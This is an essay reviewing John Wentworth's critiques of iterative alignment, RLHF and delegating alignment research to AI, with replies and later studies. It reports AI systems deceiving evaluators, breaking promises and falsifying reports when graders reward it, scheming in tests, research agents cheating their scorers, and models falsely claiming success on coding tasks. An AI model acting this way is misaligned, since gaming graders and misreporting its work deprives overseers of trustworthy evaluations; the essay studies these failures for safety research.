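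### Where the risk lies and where work helps

Wentworth's opening argument moves too quickly from where the danger is to where people should work. Suppose iteration works in 60 per cent of worlds, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and fails in the other 40 per cent, where the chance is 70 per cent. The total risk is 31 per cent, with 3 percentage points from the worlds where iteration works and 28 from those where it fails. About 90 per cent of the risk is therefore where Wentworth says it is. But halving the risk where iteration works would remove 1.5 points, while cutting it by 2 per cent where iteration fails would remove only 0.56. Work on the worlds where iteration fails would have to cut their risk by more than about 5.4 per cent to do better.

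In the comments, Wentworth argued that most of the problems that are easy to fix will get fixed anyway. Customers complain, engineers log bugs and companies hire testers, so ordinary business will fix any fault that people can readily see. Alignment researchers who do more of the same would change the outcome only in the few worlds where commercial effort falls just short. His critic replied that the usefulness of iteration is a matter of degree, and that there may be many worlds in the middle where extra research decides the outcome. Wentworth thought they were rare, but gave no evidence. He also said that relying on iteration to align AGI would fail with probability close to 1. If he is right, iteration works in hardly any worlds, and the opening argument is unnecessary.

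People can also make a problem easier to iterate on, for example by building small test cases that fail in the same way. Wentworth agreed, and said this was the main reason he valued interpretability. In the illustration, moving one per cent of worlds from the group where iteration fails to the group where it works would lower the overall risk by 0.65 points, more than cutting the risk in the harder group by a fiftieth would.

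### What RLHF leaves behind

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between pairs of them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developers want good answers, but this training rewards answers that look good to the raters.

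Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knew of no other alignment strategy that actively makes problems harder to see. He argued that, like the executive's bonus scheme, RLHF might fix some problems in the short term but would favour the kinds of mistake that people regularly overlook. He stressed that this requires no cunning from the model and applies even to weak systems.

On a modest reading of this claim, RLHF removes the flaws people can see and leaves the rest. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, raters can see 80 of them, and training removes 95 per cent of those 80. Of the 24 flaws that remain, 20 are invisible to raters. The model is much better than before, but a developer who sees only four flaws might trust it too much. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not make RLHF terrible.

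The executive's developers did something worse by turning visible errors into hidden ones. If training merely disguised 30 of the 76 flaws it appeared to remove, 54 would remain, 50 of them hidden. The developer would still see only four, and so could not distinguish this case from the milder one by counting visible flaws. To tell the two apart, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answers and the raters do not.

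### Experiments on hidden flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such an experiment with small models of the time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and student programmers had ten minutes to check it. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their work more often and made more mistakes:

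| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

These figures seemed to support the stronger reading, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, which left too little information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not recognise a correct one. When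 Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accepted that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and said this had already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

The original team replied, in a response printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in practice and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either. This is a better defense of hiding part of the text from the reward model than of hiding it from the model that answers the questions, because a model that can't see the relevant passage can't learn to answer correctly but can still learn to be persuasive.

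The programming result is more reliable. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would have been somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The developers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and some of the resulting faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote themselves. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. This resembles what happened to the executive's dashboard.

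*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more recent evidence. A model that aims to please its grader will behave identically to one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the team changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped these preferences.

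Both copies then took a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The team used versions saved during one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late version also followed the grader more often on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, though this trend was weaker on some tasks.

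The 87 per cent was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents. It behaved honestly mainly when it thought that honesty would score well. If developers punish such a model for lying, they may teach it only where lying gets caught. More generally, training a model against a monitor can remove the signs of misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour itself. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page says that the fall in visible misbehaviour among the most capable models could mean that they are becoming aligned or only that they are getting better at pleasing graders.

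The study is limited to a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and its grader was automated rather than human. It therefore supports Wentworth's account of how training hides problems but provides little evidence about RLHF in particular. It also counts against the word "uniquely", because an automated grader evidently creates a similar danger.

Two of the saved versions wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. As Shlegeris expected, models trained this way think about what will be noticed, which gives an overseer something to find. But that reasoning would not help the overseer find an effect that neither the overseer nor the model had considered.

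### Could careful iteration succeed?

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agreed with Wentworth that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence by trial and error would be reckless and would probably fail, but he disagreed that anyone could know this in advance. Harms proposes training an AI to be corrigible and nothing else. Wentworth had used the 2022 essay to argue that this could not work with existing methods. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) imagined starting with an only roughly corrigible AI about as clever as a very bright person, with up to thousands of copies running. People would control the number of copies, read their reasoning, study their internals and set traps for them. Harms thought that watchful staff might notice a jump in ability and stop. He also expected that an AI trained to report its own faults would help look for them.

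Harms guessed that a sudden jump in capabilities had a 25 per cent chance of ruining the project, deception or hidden problems 50 per cent, and confusion about what corrigibility is 70 per cent. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 30 per cent. He described the numbers as thinking aloud, but they are still very pessimistic, even though he rejected Wentworth's certainty.

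In replies that are evidently his, Wentworth objected most to the idea that the AI would search its own mind for faults. Training can reward the AI for reports that sound like the result of such a search, but there is no way to check during training that the search took place, and faking the report may be easier. Harms compared this to testing a student's algebra. He said the student might be cheating, but harder questions, essays and an examiner who leaves the room all provide more evidence. Wentworth answered that people who measure something easy as a sign of something hard are usually not measuring what they think they are, and often do best to ignore the result.

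Work by Højmark and colleagues gives some support to both men. They first changed models' beliefs about one authority at a time, but the results did not show whom a model was trying to please. For instance, models trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leaders must favour it too. The team had been measuring the wrong thing, as Wentworth would expect. They discovered this by testing the method on models whose loyalties they already knew, and they fixed it by setting two authorities against each other. In this case, the iterative loop worked on a hidden problem. However, nobody has a superintelligence with known loyalties to test against, and the team was unsure whether the method would work on models that can recognise planted beliefs.

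Companies have used the same process on other faults. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in controlled tests of several leading models, the company and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing something else. They then developed an early method to reduce it. Højmark and colleagues point out that the improvement carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Some of the improvement may therefore have been the kind of success Wentworth warned about.

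Harms was also imagining an unusually careful organisation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* described how Anthropic had several times let its training process reward or penalise the reasoning that models write before answering. Developers rely on this reasoning to spot misbehaviour. One such mistake affected 8 per cent of training environments. Redwood thought that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught it, if the checker knew what to look for.

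## 2022 to 2026: against leaving alignment research to AI

Harms was counting on an AI to help look for its own faults. Many researchers hope AI will go further and do most of the alignment research itself. Wentworth first examined the version of this idea he liked best, an AI that imitates existing alignment researchers.

### Imitating the researchers

In "Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close" (17 August 2022), Wentworth called imitation the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". An accurate simulation of a team of researchers should do at least as well as the team, and it could run faster. Ideally, the researchers' minds would run on a computer for a long time, in a stable environment suited to research. But people usually had in mind a language model that predicts text. Someone might prompt it for a post that Wentworth would write in 2050, hoping the post would contain the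 solution to alignment.

To be useful, the prediction has to go well beyond the text the model has seen. But if the model predicts too well and its forecast includes an AGI takeover by 2050, the most accurate prediction would be a post written by that AGI, posing as Wentworth to influence readers. Wentworth did not know how much room there was between too little foresight and too much. Dates closer to the present are safer but would probably yield less new research.

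An obvious fix is to ask the model for text from a world where no AGI takes over. Wentworth doubted that a prompt could do this, though he thought researchers might manage it by editing the model's internals. Even then, the model would describe the most likely world of that kind. Suppose researchers have a 1-in-32 chance of solving alignment, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, prevents AGI. The researchers have then succeeded in about 97 per cent of the worlds without a takeover. If their chance is only one in a million, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent, and the model would mostly describe the aftermath of a war. Wentworth therefore thought imitation helps mainly when the researchers are already close to success.

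Commenters suggested less ambitious requests. The model could simulate a researcher reliving the same day repeatedly, with each copy reading the previous copy's notes, so that it would not have to predict the distant future. It could also imitate thousands of today's researchers at once and pass their best ideas to people. Both suggestions reduce the danger of a disguised AGI, but they still depend on today's researchers being able to solve the problem if they had much more time. Wentworth said that if AGI were a month away, prompting a model for alignment research would be the right thing to do, as long as people started with the near future and read each result before asking for more.

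### Newcomers and the field

Wentworth was harsher about less direct ways of using AI. *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (9 September 2022) answered people who wanted to fund alignment research like venture capital. They argued that funders should support almost everyone who wants to try, because a few projects produce most of the value and nobody can pick them in advance. Wentworth replied that this works only if the bets are uncorrelated, and that newcomers mostly make the same bet. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those from machine learning first propose training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another AI's internals or finding problems in its plans.

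Wentworth thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He had just trained about a dozen people in a summer programme, which he estimated had saved the median participant about three of those years. He said himself that these figures were impressions. He judged participants by how good their project ideas seemed to him, so the programme would also have looked successful if it had only taught them to share his tastes. They had spent two days learning to imagine what he would say about their ideas, and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky.

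Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, saw the newcomers' ideas as whole research topics that people had mistaken for solutions. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make them work, but he did not think they were bad ideas. On that view, a newcomer should look for a manageable question within the topic instead of dropping it.

Quintin Pope, another commenter, objected that people reason poorly about such ideas without experiments, and that the field's grounds for dismissing them were often wrong. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove an idea will fail in a field this young, so when one looks unlikely to work, most people should move on and leave one or two to examine it. This rule is sensible if people can reliably judge which ideas are unlikely to work, but Pope doubted that they can.

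Radford Neal worried that a newcomer who hears a mentor reject one idea after another during training may stop looking for mistakes in the rejections, when one of those mistakes could be the breakthrough. Wentworth said that for this reason he gave his students little feedback on their ideas and wanted them to find the holes in their own plans, preferably among peers. He reported that participants sometimes told him they had predicted his objection and still disagreed with it, which is some evidence that they had kept their independence.

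In December 2024, Wentworth extended the charge to most of the field. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, although he lost them in the park. People who choose hard problems make no progress and leave, while those who choose easy ones get results and more funding, so the field fills up with people working on easy problems. Wentworth also thought people flinch from hard problems and then find excuses, such as the hope that near-term AIs will solve them. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He took for granted that most research misses the point and referred doubters to his earlier critiques, so the essay explains the supposed failure without adding evidence for it. One reviewer replied that much of this "streetlighting" is a sensible preference for problems people can make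 progress on, which is a good defence if the easier problems lead towards the harder ones.

### The client and the expert

Wentworth set out his main argument against delegation in March 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thought that anyone who asked an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. Most proposals try to make the AI a better expert, but he expected the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle.

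The first danger is that the client and the expert may each believe they have understood the other when neither has. Wentworth reused his example of the person who asks GPT-3 about its own proposal and trusts the answer.

The second danger is that the client picks the wrong expert. Wentworth argued that the video is too optimistic here, because its client has already found a competent and well-meaning expert. People who can't program can't easily tell who programs well. With an AI, the equivalent choice is which behaviour to prompt or reward. The person using GPT-3 had unknowingly "hired" something that was neither an honest expert nor a deceiver. Similarly, raters who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't train a model to produce the good kind.

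The third danger is that the client never notices the failure, so the iterative design loop cannot fix it. Wentworth expected at least 30 per cent of the people who hope to outsource alignment to spot the problem in the GPT-3 example, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler. The argument does not depend on that example, which is dated now that developers train models to answer questions.

Better interfaces would help a little. In a story Wentworth retells, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. An AI's interface could likewise remind users that they are reading a network's output and not a colleague's opinion. But the rubber wheel worked because somebody knew which mistake the pilots were making. Someone designing an interface for alignment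 research would need to know which mistakes its users were likely to make, so they would have to be an expert or work closely with one.

Wentworth therefore advised people who hope to delegate alignment to first become experts in aligning AI much more capable than humans. He did not expect anyone to master this in time, but thought partial knowledge would still help. Someone managing the AI who has thought about dangers other than deception is more likely to ask why its answer should be true.

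### Is checking easier than producing?

The most common reply was that people routinely delegate work they could not do themselves, because checking the result is easier. Wentworth answered that successful delegation usually has another explanation. Often the boss could have done the work, or the product is standardised and other experts would notice if it were bad. He gave the example of his uncle, who works in the septic business and had paid someone to write a customer-tracking app that was a mess. A commenter pointed out that nobody needs to program to see that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not tell which developer would do better and could not afford to find out by buying one complete app after another.

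Another commenter listed things that were hard to make but easy to check, including the moon landing and the Covid vaccines. People could check these by looking at the result, but they can check a superintelligence's alignment that way only after building it, when a mistake might be irreversible. Before then, they have to judge the design, which is more like choosing an app's developer than trying out the app.

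A review printed under *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, apparently by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, makes the best case that people could check an AI's alignment research. The reviewer did not think understanding a good idea is as hard as inventing it, because then someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. An AI could also be trained to explain its answers as clearly as possible. But the reviewer warned that nobody can easily test whether this training carries over to alignment research, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless one. The review concludes that delegation could be useful to people who go one step at a time and have strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

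Another objection is that people who cannot recognise a good solution from an AI will not recognise one from a human researcher either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. One reply was that people who plan to delegate are often trying to avoid the hard problems, so they learn less about what a solution should look like. A researcher who hoped to automate the work said this was untrue of them, since they were studying alignment partly so that they could automate it later. Wentworth's advice still holds, because people who do the research themselves get better at checking it. But the objection shows that he was arguing against careless delegation, and that human research does not guarantee a good solution.

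In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which parts of the research people can check. Some work improves a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people disagree about what a result means but can run another experiment or check the mathematics. People can only think and argue about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether the overall case for a system's safety holds up. Carlsmith notes that people have a poor record of settling such arguments.

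Carlsmith proposes to automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, AIs could run many experiments on oversight methods, or study how a model trained on checkable tasks behaves on others. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers without any conceptual breakthrough that only argument could confirm. Wentworth would disagree mainly with this. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, and can recover from failures, while alignment always depends on fallible human judgement. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, even if Carlsmith's plan works.

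### Proofs and experiments

The strongest support for the view that checking work is easier than doing it comes from mathematics. If an AI writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, people who could not have found the proof can rely on it, as long as they confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Alignment has no checker like this because nobody has formally defined what it means for an AI to pursue what people want.

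AI systems have begun to do alignment research, so far mostly on problems where results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude, the company's AI model, looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than people. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 per cent right and training on correct answers would raise the strong model to 80 per cent, a method that gets it to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

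Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' top methods on a full-sized commercial model, however, it made no significant difference. The company thought this might reflect the limits of a single early trial.

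Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents found ways to cheat even though a remote program held the correct answers and did the scoring. For example, an agent could submit both possible answers to a question in turn and learn which was right from the change in its score. No one on the team had predicted the tricks the agents used, and blocking some led to new ones. The team disqualified the cases it found. It also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than it would have needed to invent them, which is good evidence for the reviewer's principle. But the team knew the problem well and had the answers, so it was close to being the expert client Wentworth recommended.

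*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave Claude agents ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents improved the models' scores on three to five tests for each fault. The team then evaluated the models with a test the agents had never seen, and with an audit in which an AI invented new scenarios and judged the model's behaviour. Models trained with the leading methods beat the untrained models on the unseen test for all ten faults. When agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over.

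The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The improvements may also have made the model worse at following instructions. Its measured ability to do so fell with every winning method, and the team's check would have missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same model to get a higher score by chance.

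The most ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of a somewhat more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on the audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same score, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an AI can learn to satisfy an audit than of how the model would behave elsewhere. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more modestly titled version of the study, cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

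These experiments fit Carlsmith's expectation that measurable work would be easiest to automate. They do not address Wentworth's main worry, which was dangers that nobody has thought to measure. Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A new or very rare fault will have no test, so the agents will have nothing to improve on.

### Convincing but wrong

In January 2025, Wentworth argued that the more likely failure is that early AIs will produce flawed alignment work that looks sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops a similar argument in much more detail. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, and examines how this could go wrong even if the AIs are not trying to sabotage the work.

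Alignment research can go wrong in two ways. First, individual studies can contain errors nobody catches. Researchers cannot release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much these reveal. Second, every study can be correct but people can combine them badly. Ten papers may each suggest that the next model is safe, but if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong together, just as a stack of AI overseers can fail together if they share a weakness.

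Bowkis and colleagues also respond to the objection that people make such errors too. They expect AI's errors to be harder to find. One reason is that RLHF leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss, which is also Wentworth's complaint about it. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers already have reason to be careful with current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

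They draw a different practical conclusion from Wentworth, who wanted people to become better clients. They mainly want to make the AIs reliable at work that people cannot easily judge, and they treat this as an open research problem. They propose a direct test of the dispute, in which one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to find them with AI help. They also propose giving non-experts finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen, and measuring how often the non-experts reach the right conclusion with the AI's help.
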